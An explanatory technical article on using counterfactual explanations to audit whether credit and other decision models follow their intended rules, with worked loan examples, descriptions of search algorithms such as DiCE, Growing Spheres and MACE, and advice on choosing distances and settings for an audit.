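# Counterfactual explanations as a way to audit whether a model follows its intended rules

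## What a counterfactual explanation is, and what an audit of intended rules asks

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to an input that would give a model a different output. In the usual example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells them that its model would have made an offer at £45,000. This gives the applicant a target. It also shows a point at which the model's decision switches, so anyone who knows the rule the model should follow can check whether that rule switches at the same point. Counterfactual explanations (often just "counterfactuals") can therefore be used for auditing. Supporters of this use argue that one counterfactual can reveal what would otherwise take a great many test cases to find. Critics answer that it reveals only one point on the model's rule, and that the company under audit often decides which point to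 show.

In formal terms, a model is a function f that takes an input x, such as an applicant's income, debt and postcode, and returns an output f(x), such as "approve" or "refuse". The input that actually occurred is the factual instance. Given some measure d of the distance between two inputs, the counterfactual x′ is the solution of

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The model's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its decision switches, so finding x′ means finding the nearest part of that boundary. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), a theoretical study of auditing, uses this definition with straight-line distance for d. A different choice of d can give a different x′. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), there is no single definition of a counterfactual, because different sets of reasonable requirements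 lead to different kinds of explanation. In causal research, "counterfactual" refers to what would happen in the world if something changed, whereas here only the model's input changes.

The idea in its present form comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017). Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, discusses whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Explaining a model's internal logic is difficult because a modern network may contain millions of interacting variables, which no layperson could follow, and because companies want to keep their models secret. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model, without revealing the model's internal logic. They wanted counterfactuals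 to help affected people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

Wachter and colleagues did not include auditing among those aims, and they thought large-scale statistical analysis was a better way to uncover systematic bias. Yet one of their demonstrations works as a small audit. They trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score, then computed what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. For the three white students, only the exam score changed. For the two Black students, both the exam score and race changed. One of them would have needed to be white and to have an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28.0. These statements show a reader that the prediction depends on race, without requiring any knowledge of the network's 941 weights. However, they warn that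 a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

### Purpose, intended rule and deployed model

In the law-school case, the reader supplies the standard that race should make no difference. An audit has to state its standard explicitly, and there is more than one candidate. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy objective the designer builds into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system does). A similar division works for decision models. The purpose is what the organisation wants to achieve, such as lending to people who will repay. The intended rule is the decision rule laid down by the designer, a policy or the law. The deployed model is the function f that produces the decisions. The intended rule corresponds only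 loosely to the design specification, because it may be in a policy document and never enter the training process.

Misspecification can mean that the deployed model departs from the intended rule, or that the intended rule does not fully serve its purpose. A counterfactual audit measures only the first problem. It can reveal the second only if a reader objects to a counterfactual even though it follows the rule.

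Amazon's experimental résumé screener, an example used by Rudner and Toner, shows why the choice of intended rule matters. The company wanted the tool to give strong candidates high ratings, but trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before, so in practice the goal became giving high ratings to similar résumés. The tool reproduced the gender disparity in Amazon's hiring and marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". If an auditor had taken resemblance to past hires as the intended rule, a counterfactual in which deleting the word "women's" raises the rating would have passed, because the edited résumé does look more like the earlier ones. A recruiter reading the same counterfactual would probably have objected, which would have exposed the problem with the rule. If the auditor had instead started from a rule that sex must not affect the rating, the counterfactual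 would have shown a clear violation.

Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) describe the less formal kind of check in *counterfactuals*, a paper on the software package of the same name. If a counterfactual proposes changing an applicant's gender or lowering their income to get a loan offer, the model may be biased, because neither change should have that effect. This check uses the user's knowledge of the subject in place of a written rule. Often that knowledge is all that is available, but relying on it makes the result depend on who reads the counterfactual.

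### A loan model with a hidden penalty

Suppose a lender's intended rule is to approve an applicant if income − 0.5 × debt is at least 30, with all amounts in thousands, and postcode must not matter. The deployed model calculates the same score but subtracts 6 if the applicant lives in a flagged postcode. The model could have learned this penalty from past lending decisions without anyone choosing it. Yadav and colleagues give home postcode as an example of a feature that an auditor might well suspect, since it can act as a proxy for race even when the data leave race out.

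Now take an applicant with an income of 34, a debt of 14 and a flagged postcode.

| | Score | Decision | Income needed, all else equal | Debt needed, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 34 − 7 = 27 | Refuse | 37 | 8 |
| Deployed model | 34 − 7 − 6 = 21 | Refuse | 43 | None is low enough |

The refusal is correct under the rule, so a reviewer who checks decisions one by one would pass it. But the rule and the model have different counterfactuals. With debt and postcode fixed, the rule would approve the applicant at an income of 37, while the model requires 43. The difference is greater for debt, where the rule would approve the applicant once the debt fell to 8, but the model would still refuse even with no debt.

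Switching only this applicant's postcode would not have revealed the fault, because the applicant scores 27 with an unflagged postcode and is still refused. The penalty changes the decision only for flagged applicants whose income minus half their debt is at least 30 but below 36. To test for feature sensitivity, meaning whether changing one feature alone can ever change the model's decision, an auditor would have to find someone in that range.

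The figure of 43 shows that the model departs from the rule, but not why. A model with a threshold of 36 for everybody would give the same figure, and so would one that weighted debt at about 0.93 instead of 0.5. A different distance could reveal the reason. If d allows a change of postcode and counts it as smaller than a change of 6 in income, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 37 together with an unflagged postcode, which explicitly includes the forbidden feature.

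### Why good test accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of cases held back from training. Suppose one applicant in ten has a flagged postcode, and one in ten of those falls in the band where the penalty changes the decision. The loan model then agrees with the intended rule on 99% of applicants. If the test set's "right answers" are past decisions by loan officers who applied the same penalty, the model scores 100% and the intended rule scores 99%.

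This happens with real data. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test sets often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on them keeps its high score until deployment. One of their examples is a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific markers, which happened to correlate with how common the disease was at each hospital.

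*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a widely used collection of real and fake news on which classifiers are routinely reported to exceed 98% accuracy. The 21,417 real articles all come from one newswire, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label separated the two classes perfectly, because they share no labels. Verma then removed the labels, the news agency's name and thousands of duplicates. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, because the newswire's house style remained. On an independently built set of fact-checked political claims, the same kind of model ranked true and false statements barely better than chance. Those claims are short, so some of the drop may come from the change of format, but that would not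 easily explain the perfect score from subject labels alone. The models were intended to flag falsehood, but they had learned something closer to flagging any text that did not read like newswire copy.

A good score also does not identify a single model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training processes that can produce many distinct models with equivalent test performance but different behavior in use. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) gives an extreme example with two imagined diagnostic models, one that reads signs of disease in a scan and one that reads how the patient lies on the table. If sick and healthy patients always lie differently, the two models make identical predictions and have identical validation records. A single sick patient in a healthy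 patient's posture would distinguish them, but ordinary test data may never include that patient. A counterfactual search can construct such missing cases because it alters the input until the decision switches.

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), a paper in law and AI, separates the two questions in another way. The experimenters train neural networks on cases that follow known rules for a welfare benefit. They measure ordinary accuracy, then test the networks on special sets of cases, each built around one condition of the rules, such as the one combining age and gender. This method checks only the conditions that someone thought to write down, so it would miss the postcode penalty unless the auditor already suspected postcode.

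### How to judge a counterfactual, and what the auditor can see

Four measures of quality are common in the literature, and the benchmark library *CEL* (2026) covers all of them. Validity is whether the changed input gets the other output from the model. For the loan applicant, an income of 43 is valid and an income of 40 is not. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the factual instance, often measured by adding up the absolute changes in each feature. Sparsity is how few features the counterfactual changes. Plausibility is how much it resembles real data. Dandl and colleagues measure plausibility by distance from the closest training examples, and *CEL* measures it by likelihood under a statistical model of the data.

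Sparsity and proximity can favour different counterfactuals. For the loan applicant, sparsity favours raising income to 43, a single change, while proximity may favour an income of 37 and a new postcode. Both are valid, but only the second involves postcode.

Validity matters most in an audit, because an invalid counterfactual is a false statement about the model. Some other measures are poorly suited to audits. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) includes an "oracle score", which measures whether two independently trained classifiers agree that the counterfactual belongs to the new class. If the deployed model approves a loan when only the applicant's gender is changed, two sound classifiers would disagree with the deployed model, and the counterfactual would score poorly even though it is exactly what the auditor needs to find.

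An auditor's access to a model determines what they can verify. The provider holds the model and supplies the explanations, and the auditor checks the model. An auditor with full access, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call white-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, can inspect the model's internal workings and could read the postcode penalty directly from the loan formula. An auditor with query-only, or black-box, access chooses inputs and sees the outputs, which is enough to submit an income of 37 with a flagged postcode and see that the model refuses the loan. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least query access, because such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system being examined.

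Explanation-only access falls below that minimum, because the auditor sees the counterfactuals that the provider hands over but cannot query the model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines this arrangement as the most restricted of its access levels. The auditor can still compare a reported income of 43 with the rule's 37 and find the mismatch, provided that the provider reports the 43 truthfully.

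## How counterfactual explanations are computed

A person can find a counterfactual by hand for a loan model with three features. A neural network with fifty features has too many possible inputs to try them all, so the search needs an algorithm. Exact algorithms find a counterfactual and prove that none is closer to the factual instance, while heuristic algorithms find one that is probably close but don't prove that it is the closest.

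This difference matters in an audit. Suppose a heuristic search returns a counterfactual in which the loan applicant's income is 46, but the intended rule requires only 37. The model may depart from the rule, or the search may have overshot. An auditor with query access can find out by submitting the same application with an income of 37. If the model refuses it, the model departs from the rule. An auditor without query access cannot make this check and has to know how the search works.

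### Gradient search

Wachter and colleagues treat the search as the same kind of optimisation that trains a neural network. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit the data. Here the weights stay fixed and the input moves instead, so as to minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term of the loss penalises a prediction that misses the target output y′, and the second penalises distance from the factual instance x. The weight λ sets the trade-off between them. The search starts with a small λ, solves for the counterfactual x′, then raises λ and solves again until the prediction is close enough to the target.

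The loan applicant has an income of 34 and scores 21 under the deployed model, but needs a score of 30. Suppose only income may change and d divides the change in income by 12. With λ = 0.01, the minimum lies at an income of 38.8, well short of the 43 needed for a score of 30. With λ = 0.1 it lies at 42.6, and with λ = 1 at 42.96. The solution approaches the threshold as λ grows but never reaches it, so whoever runs the search must either accept a small tolerance or aim slightly past the threshold.

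For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where the sum runs over the features k. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median of how far people's values lie from the feature's median value. Dividing by it makes a given change cheaper in a feature that varies widely, and a few extreme values barely affect it. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features untouched, which makes the counterfactual sparse.

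Their law-school experiment shows how much a counterfactual depends on the choice of distance. They first used plain squared distance, which treats one point of grade average and one point of exam score as equally large, although exam scores vary far more. Once the search had to use a permitted value for race, the counterfactual for one student raised the grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. For the same student and network, the weighted distance left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

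Gradient search needs the rate at which the output responds to each feature, so it suits someone who has access to the model's internals. It does not work when the model returns only "approve" or "refuse", or on decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. It takes little extra work, since any optimiser that can train the model can also run the search. However, it can get stuck at a local minimum, a point that is better than all its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report that gradient methods can propose much larger changes than necessary and may miss a counterfactual that exists.

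### Diverse counterfactuals with DiCE

A single counterfactual may change only income and leave the postcode penalty out of sight. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the gradient method to produce k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together. Their tool, DiCE, minimises

average prediction loss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K).

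K is a table with one row and one column per counterfactual. The entry in row i and column j is 1 / (1 + the distance between cᵢ and cⱼ), and det(K) is the table's determinant. With two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + distance)², so two identical counterfactuals score 0, two at distance 1 score 0.75, and two at distance 3 score about 0.94. The term favors counterfactuals that are spread out, but the score levels off as distance grows, so it does not push them extremely far apart.

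Mothilal and colleagues also changed the prediction term. A squared error keeps pushing the output towards 1 even after the decision has switched, which makes the change to the input larger than necessary. Their version stops penalising once the model's probability for the desired class reaches about 0.73. This is still above the usual cut-off of 0.5, so the penalty pushes the counterfactual somewhat past the decision boundary. To find the boundary itself, an auditor has to move back from the counterfactual towards the original instance.

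DiCE's gradient version needs a differentiable model, starts from random points and runs for at most 5,000 steps. On four public datasets, nearly all the counterfactuals it returned were valid and distinct, but they were further from the factual instance than those from methods that optimise distance alone. It does not guarantee the minimum distance, but it can reveal features that a single nearest counterfactual would leave out. In data about criminal defendants, for example, one person would have received bail if they had been white, or if the charge had been a misdemeanour instead of a felony. The paper notes that the first counterfactual raises the question of racial bias.

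After the search, DiCE tries to restore numerical features to their original values as long as the decision stays switched, but it does not do this for categorical features such as race. A counterfactual that changes both race and income may therefore include an unnecessary change of race. The auditor should restore the original race and query the model again, because race mattered at that point only if the decision reverts.

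### Searching with queries alone

Many auditors can see only a model's decisions. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) presents the Growing Spheres algorithm, designed for this situation. An auditor can use it by submitting inputs and reading the resulting classes, without training data or knowledge of the model.

With all features on the same scale, the algorithm draws random points in a small ball around the factual instance. If any of them get the other decision, the ball is too large to locate the nearest boundary, so the algorithm halves the radius until none does. It then draws points in shells, each a little further out, until at least one point switches the decision, and keeps the closest such point. This point usually differs from the factual instance in every feature. A second stage therefore resets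 features to their original values one by one, starting with the smallest change, and stops just before the decision would switch back.

The result is valid but only approximately minimal. Random points can miss a narrow region where the decision differs, and the second stage tries resetting features in only one order. The search can also require many queries. In a test on news articles with 58 features, Laugel and colleagues used shells 0.001 wide and 10,000 points per shell. At those settings, reaching a boundary at a distance of 0.5 would take about 500 shells and five million queries. An auditor could run that many on their own copy of a model, but probably not through a provider's metered interface.

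CFNOW, a more recent tool, also works in two stages. It first finds any input that changes the class and then improves that input, according to the review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026). CFNOW accepts tables, images and text by converting them into table-like features, although editing text raises its own problems.

DiCE also has a random variant that needs only queries, and its published code applies "nearest" loosely. By default, it makes 1,000 copies of the factual instance. In the first round it overwrites one randomly picked feature in each copy with a random permitted value, and keeps every copy whose decision switches. In the second round it overwrites another randomly picked feature in the same copies, so most copies now have two changes. It always completes this second round, even if the first found enough counterfactuals. After that, it makes further changes only until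 it has as many counterfactuals as the user requested. If it has more than that, it picks among them at random.

Distance does not affect that choice. The tool can randomly pick a counterfactual with two changes over one with a single change, and it does not favor an income of 43 over an income of 150. The library documentation page *DICE* confirms that the random variant ignores the user's weight for proximity. If the tool has the training data, a final step can trim changes to numerical features. Two rounds take about 2,000 queries, far fewer than Growing Spheres may need, but the result is only a valid point, not necessarily a close one. DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model* lists the library's other options for arbitrary models, which are a genetic algorithm and a lookup among stored data points.

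### Searching through real cases

A search can also use real people from a dataset. The simplest method of this kind, WhatIf (2019), returns the most similar person who received the other decision. NICE starts from a similar person who received the other decision and whom the model classified correctly, then copies that person's values into the original case one feature at a time until the decision switches. Dandl and colleagues include both methods in their R package. Both need data as well as queries to the model.

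FACE, which Poyiadzi and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches a graph in which each node is a person in the data and links join people with similar features. The links are shorter where the data are dense. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds a route from the factual instance to a person whom the model confidently places in the other class. Every step on the route is a real profile, so the route resembles a course of action someone could follow. Building the graph requires comparing many pairs of people, but later searches can reuse it.

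WhatIf finds the nearest counterfactual among the people in the dataset, and FACE finds the shortest path through them to one, but neither finds the nearest possible counterfactual. This can cause a false alarm. Suppose a lender's model follows the intended rule exactly, but nobody comparable to our applicant has an income between 36 and 41. A search through real cases would report 41 where the rule gives 37, because the dataset has no comparable cases in between. As before, submitting an income of 37 to the model resolves the question.

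The third method in the R package, MOC, uses a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate inputs, combines and mutates them, and scores each on validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. It returns every candidate that no other candidate beats on all four scores, so the user doesn't have to choose weights to combine the scores beforehand. Some of these candidates may be invalid. In one credit example, MOC returned 53 candidates, and only 22 reached the desired prediction.

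In 2025, Dandl and colleagues compared the three methods on six datasets and five kinds of model. WhatIf was the fastest but changed the most features. MOC performed best overall, with NICE close behind, though no method was best in every case. NICE stayed nearer to real data than MOC but slowed down as the number of features grew, because with 100 features it may have to evaluate 5,050 inputs for each of its three settings. The study compared heuristics only with one another, so it does not show how far any of them fell from the true minimum, which requires an exact solver to measure.

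### Exact solvers

For a linear model, the smallest change that reaches the threshold is easy to find. It starts with the features that raise the score most per unit of distance. The problem is harder when some features must be whole numbers, can move only one way or cannot move at all. In 2019 Ustun and colleagues handled these conditions with mixed-integer programming, which minimises a quantity when some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

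A single decision tree is nearly as simple. It divides the inputs into regions, called leaves, and gives one decision in each. In *Desiderata for Interpretability*, Sokol and Flach (2019) compute in advance a table of which conditions, and how many, must change to get from each leaf to every other. To explain a decision, their method looks up the nearest leaf with a different outcome.

Most tree-based models combine hundreds of trees, so a change that flips one tree's prediction may not flip the ensemble's. An older heuristic called feature tweaking takes each tree that doesn't give the desired prediction and finds the smallest change that would flip it. It then keeps the smallest of these changes that also flips the ensemble. This can miss a counterfactual that requires several trees' predictions to change together. OCEAN (2021), an exact formulation that Vidal and Ferry describe, covers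 all trees at once. A yes-or-no variable at each depth of each tree records whether the counterfactual goes left or right. Constraints make these branches consistent with a single set of feature values, and the solver minimises the distance from the original input.

MACE, which Karimi and colleagues published in 2020, finds the nearest counterfactual exactly through a series of yes-or-no checks. It translates the model and the distance into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether any input within a distance δ gets the other output. For our applicant, with distance measured as the change in income, the answer is yes for δ = 16, no for 8, yes for 12 and yes for 10. Each check halves the remaining interval, which narrows toward 9, the smallest change that works. The method applies to any model built from linear arithmetic and if-then branches, including trees and some neural networks.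 Mohammadi and colleagues applied mixed-integer programming to neural networks in 2021. A common kind of artificial neuron is either on or off for a given input, and each one adds a yes-or-no variable to the problem, so large networks soon take too long to solve.

These solvers need the full model, or at least an exact description of it. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time, but many practical cases are manageable. Vidal and Ferry cite estimates that the best mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. In a 2026 comparison summarised in the survey, Khouna and colleagues found that constraint programming, which searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions, was the most versatile approach for tree ensembles. The same group has also used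 an index built in advance to return optimal counterfactuals within milliseconds.

Unlike heuristics, exact solvers can prove that a counterfactual does not exist. If an exact solver finds no debt level at which our applicant would get the loan, then there is none, whereas DiCE's sampling may have missed one. The proof covers only the model given to the solver, so the auditor still has to confirm that the provider is using the same model.

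### How few queries are enough?

In *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) provide a guarantee for auditors who have only query access. They measure distance by the number of features changed. The guarantee applies only to monotone models, in which raising a given feature can push the decision in only one direction. The loan model is monotone because more income never hurts an applicant, and more debt or a flagged postcode never helps.

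The obvious approach is to try every single feature, then every pair, and so on. With 1,000 yes-or-no features and a counterfactual that needs two changes, this could take 1,000 queries for single features and another 499,500 for pairs. Blanc and colleagues' algorithm needs about

S^O(Δ) × log d

queries. Here d is the number of features and Δ is the number of changes that the nearest counterfactual needs. S, which they call the model's sensitivity, is the largest number of features that could each switch the decision alone at any one input. In the loan model S is at most 3. The O in the exponent hides a constant, so the formula describes how the cost grows and does not give an exact count. The cost rises only slowly with the number of features, provided that S and Δ are small.

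The algorithm treats the model as a decision tree, even if the full tree would be far too large to build. The factual instance follows one branch of this tree. A counterfactual with a single change must alter a feature that this branch tests, because otherwise it would end at the same leaf. The algorithm can therefore ignore all other features. For two changes, it follows the branches that split off from the first and looks for a second change among the features they test. It builds only the parts of the tree that it visits.

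For yes-or-no features, the algorithm returns every optimal counterfactual with high probability. For general features, it returns every set of features that an optimal counterfactual could change. Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, even if it only has to find one optimal counterfactual.

The guarantee depends on the distance. For our applicant, income is the only feature that can switch the decision alone, so the algorithm would return only {income}. This answer is correct and complete, but it does not mention postcode. For an otherwise identical applicant with an income of 40, the algorithm would return income, debt and postcode as three separate one-feature changes. The auditor also has to justify assuming monotonicity. If one of the intended rules is that a higher income must never hurt an applicant, the auditor cannot assume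 that the model follows it.

### Group counterfactuals

A lender may refuse thousands of people, and no auditor can read a separate counterfactual for each. A group counterfactual replaces them with one change vector that a cluster of similar people shares. Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, describe how GLANCE, a 2024 method by Kavouras and colleagues, computes such vectors:

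1. Compute an individual counterfactual for every person with some base method, and record the change that it makes.
2. Treat each person as a cluster. For every pair of clusters, add the distance between their positions to 1 minus the cosine similarity of their changes. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction, whatever their size.
3. Merge the closest pair, and average their positions and changes in proportion to cluster size.
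4. Repeat until k clusters remain, each with one shared vector.

A new applicant receives the vector of the nearest cluster. A shared vector will not switch the decision for everyone, so the validity of a group counterfactual is the share of members whose decision it switches. The method requires one search per person plus a comparison of all pairs. Its accuracy and the access to the model it needs depend on the base method.

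In an audit, this merging can hide a fault. Suppose two applicants each have an income of 34 and a debt of 14, but only the first lives in a flagged postcode. The deployed model requires 9 more from the first and 3 more from the second. Both changes point in the same direction, and the applicants differ only in postcode, so the method will tend to merge them early. Their shared vector is then an increase of 6, which is enough for the second applicant but too little for the first. Averaging has also removed the difference of 6 that exposed the penalty. An auditor should therefore cluster the two groups separately and compare their vectors, or at least report validity for each group.

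The base method also affects the groups. Stępka and Stefanowski found that when GLANCE used Wachter and colleagues' gradient search, a different random seed could produce substantially different groups. They switched to FACE, which they judged more stable. They also clustered each predicted class separately, because clusters near the decision boundary sometimes contained both classes.

Two earlier methods summarise a model in related ways. AReS, by Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), produces if-then rules that pair a description of a subgroup with a recommended change. GLOBE-CE, by Ley and colleagues (2023), gives a group one direction of change but lets the size of the step vary between people. In the loan example, this variation would preserve the difference between 3 and 9.

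### Settings for an audit and settings for recourse

Most of these tools were designed for recourse, meaning advice to an affected person on what to change. Good advice leaves out anything the person cannot alter, so Mothilal and colleagues expect users to mark such features as fixed, and Dandl and colleagues fix age and length of employment in their credit example. In an audit, fixing a feature can conceal the violation. If postcode is fixed, no counterfactual can show that the postcode penalty caused a mismatch. Protected and immutable features must therefore be free to change. DiCE has one setting for which features may vary and another for their permitted ranges. The auditor can measure the size of the gap with a second run in which only income may change.

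Plausibility requirements keep advice realistic, but they also exclude unusual inputs on which the model may misbehave. For example, one base method in humancompatible.explain, a software package that implements GLANCE, draws its changes from the most important features and the most common categories among people with the favourable outcome, which could easily exclude a rare postcode. An auditor can first search without such limits and then check whether the resulting input could occur in practice. Robust counterfactuals, which are meant to stay valid after a model update, also suit recourse better than auditing, because they are usually further from the decision boundary that an auditor is trying to locate.

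Recourse starts from refusals, but an audit should start from approvals as well. Wachter and colleagues already wanted explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions. For an approved applicant with a score of 35 in an unflagged postcode, the nearest counterfactual may change only the postcode, because the penalty for a flagged postcode would lower the score to 29.

Auditors need to record the distance measure before the search begins, because changing its scale can change which counterfactual is closest. With debt fixed, our applicant can either raise income by 9, to 43, or move to an unflagged postcode and raise income by 3, to 37. Suppose the distance is the change in income divided by a scale s, plus 1 if the postcode changes.

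| Income scale s | Cost of income 43, same postcode | Cost of income 37, new postcode | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.75 | 1.25 | Income 43 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Tie |
| 4 | 2.25 | 1.75 | Income 37 and new postcode |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row. If s is the median absolute deviation of income, it could be 12 among all adults and 4 among customers for one type of loan. The choice of reference population would then determine whether the explanation mentions postcode.

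Common default distances tend to favor counterfactuals that leave categories unchanged. One such distance divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is zero for a flagged postcode that only one applicant in ten has. Dividing by zero would make any change of postcode infinitely large, so the software has to substitute another number, which determines how readily postcode appears in the explanations. The Gower distance, the default in Dandl and colleagues' package, divides a numerical change by the feature's full range and counts any change of category as 1, so switching postcode counts as much as moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest. An auditor who suspects postcode should give it less weight in the distance, or run the search under several distances chosen in advance and report all the results.

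The middle row of the table shows why the tie-breaking rule should be recorded too. Random seeds matter for the same reason, because a provider can rerun the search with different seeds until it gets a convenient answer. Defaults differ even within humancompatible.explain, where the base method that uses DiCE has a default seed of 13 and the random-sampling method has none. DiCE's own random variant has no default seed either. A fixed seed lets a second party reproduce the result, but it does not bring the result closer to the true minimum. For a heuristic search, the auditor can run several seeds that the provider did not choose, keep the nearest valid counterfactual, and report how widely the others varied.

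## The case that counterfactuals make an efficient audit

The loan applicant's counterfactual income of 43, where the rule gives 37, could come from the postcode penalty, a threshold of 36 or a debt weight of about 0.93. Suppose the auditor requests a counterfactual for a second applicant, who has a debt of 28 and an unflagged postcode, and lets only income change. The lowest income the model approves will be 44 if the fault is the postcode penalty, 50 if it is the threshold, and 56 if it is the debt weight. This one extra counterfactual can distinguish all three faults, but a single ordinary test case can't, because it returns only "approve" or "refuse".

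Supporters of counterfactual audits base their case on this difference. A nearest counterfactual marks a point on the boundary and also implies that every input closer to the factual instance gets the same decision as that instance. An auditor who uses both facts should need far fewer questions than one who only collects decisions, and for one family of models a single question is enough.

### Turning an intended rule into a test

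The auditor first has to write the intended rule in a form that a counterfactual can contradict. The table does this for five kinds of rule a lender might have.

| Intended rule | Counterfactual that violates it | Does one example prove a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| A feature must not matter | Changes only that feature | Yes |
| More of a feature must not hurt | Gains approval by lowering the feature, or loses it by raising the feature | Yes |
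| A threshold lies at a stated value | Switches the decision at a different value | Yes, for that combination of the other features |
| An exception overrides everything else | Gains approval while the exception still applies | Yes |
| Groups face equal distances to approval | None alone; the violation is a gap between the groups' distances | No, the auditor needs a sample from each group |

When one example is enough to prove a violation, the auditor can confirm it with one or two queries. The model's decisions prove the violation regardless of how good the search for the example was.

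Many counterfactuals change several features at once. If a forbidden feature is among those changed in a true nearest counterfactual, it must have affected the decision. Suppose postcode is forbidden, and x′, the nearest counterfactual to x, changes both postcode and income. Restoring the original postcode in x′ gives an input x″ that is closer to x than x′ is, so the model must give x″ the same decision as x. Since x″ and x′ differ only in postcode but get different decisions, postcode affects the decision. The argument holds for any model, provided that every change to a feature adds to the distance. If the search was heuristic, x′ may not be the nearest counterfactual, so the auditor has to submit x″ to the model to check whether its decision differs from that for x′.

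For the loan applicant, a distance measure that gives little weight to changes in postcode produces a counterfactual with an income of 37 and an unflagged postcode. If the flag is restored, the application scores 24 and the model refuses it. The two applications differ only in postcode, which proves that postcode affects the decision. The same reasoning applies to the rule that increasing a feature must not hurt an application. If a nearest counterfactual gains approval partly by lowering income, then restoring the higher income must bring back the refusal.

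The threshold test catches the postcode penalty without changing the postcode, because the model refuses the applicant at the rule's threshold of 37. The test can also start from any flagged applicant, since the counterfactual shows the full gap of 6 even when the decision itself is correct. A reviewer who compares decisions with the rule on an ordinary test set has to come across the one applicant in a hundred whose decision the penalty changes.

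Counterfactual search is a good way to check exceptions because ordinary data rarely test them. Suppose the rule says that the lender must refuse anyone who is bankrupt, whatever their income. A linear model can only imitate this by giving bankruptcy a large penalty, say 100. The auditor takes a bankrupt applicant with a debt of 14 and an unflagged postcode, keeps the bankruptcy fixed and searches over income. The search finds that the model approves the applicant at an income of 137, although the rule requires refusal. A test set might not include any bankrupt applicants with an income that high.

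Equal distances are harder to test, because if people in flagged postcodes earn less on average, they will be further from approval even under a perfectly applied rule. The auditor can correct for this by subtracting each person's distance under the intended rule from their distance under the model. In the group-counterfactual example, the flagged applicant needs 9 more in income under the model and the other applicant needs 3 more, while both need 3 more under the rule. The excess is 6 for the flagged applicant and zero for the other. The auditor then averages these excesses over a sample from each group. This avoids attributing to the model a difference that the rule creates, although someone may still object to the rule.

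All five tests are much better at proving violations than at proving compliance. A search that finds no violation may have started from the wrong applicant or missed a region. To prove compliance, an auditor needs either an exact solver with access to the model or some knowledge of the model's form.

### Faults in credit models and written rules

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, trained two decision trees on real credit data and used counterfactuals to debug them. One tree was trained on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants, and the other on anonymised credit-bureau records released by the scoring company FICO. They had the full structure of both trees, so their program could list every counterfactual for an applicant.

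The German Credit tree produced three counterfactuals that a lender would probably want to investigate:

- The tree declined an applicant who asked for £836. It would have accepted a request for £663 or less, or for anything between £883 and £1,285.
- Another applicant would have been accepted with more than £100 in savings, but also with no savings account or one of unknown status. Having a little in savings was therefore worse than having no account.
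- A woman would have received a different decision if she had been a man.

The tree's handling of loan amounts breaks any rule that it should treat smaller requests at least as favourably as larger ones. Sokol and Flach note that decision trees often have such reversals and that the person training the model may overlook them. The savings example breaks a similar rule, and the last example breaks a rule that sex must not matter.

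One of Sokol and Flach's FICO examples shows why it helps to write the rule down first. The tree rated an applicant with 20 satisfactory credit accounts as bad, but would have rated the same applicant as good with 10 or fewer. They present this as an ordinary explanation, but a lender who expects well-managed accounts to help an applicant would count it as a violation. The test in the table's second row would have flagged it automatically.

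These are selected examples from two trees that the researchers trained themselves. They show that counterfactuals can reveal several kinds of fault, but they don't show how many counterfactuals someone has to read to find a fault, or how many faults remain.

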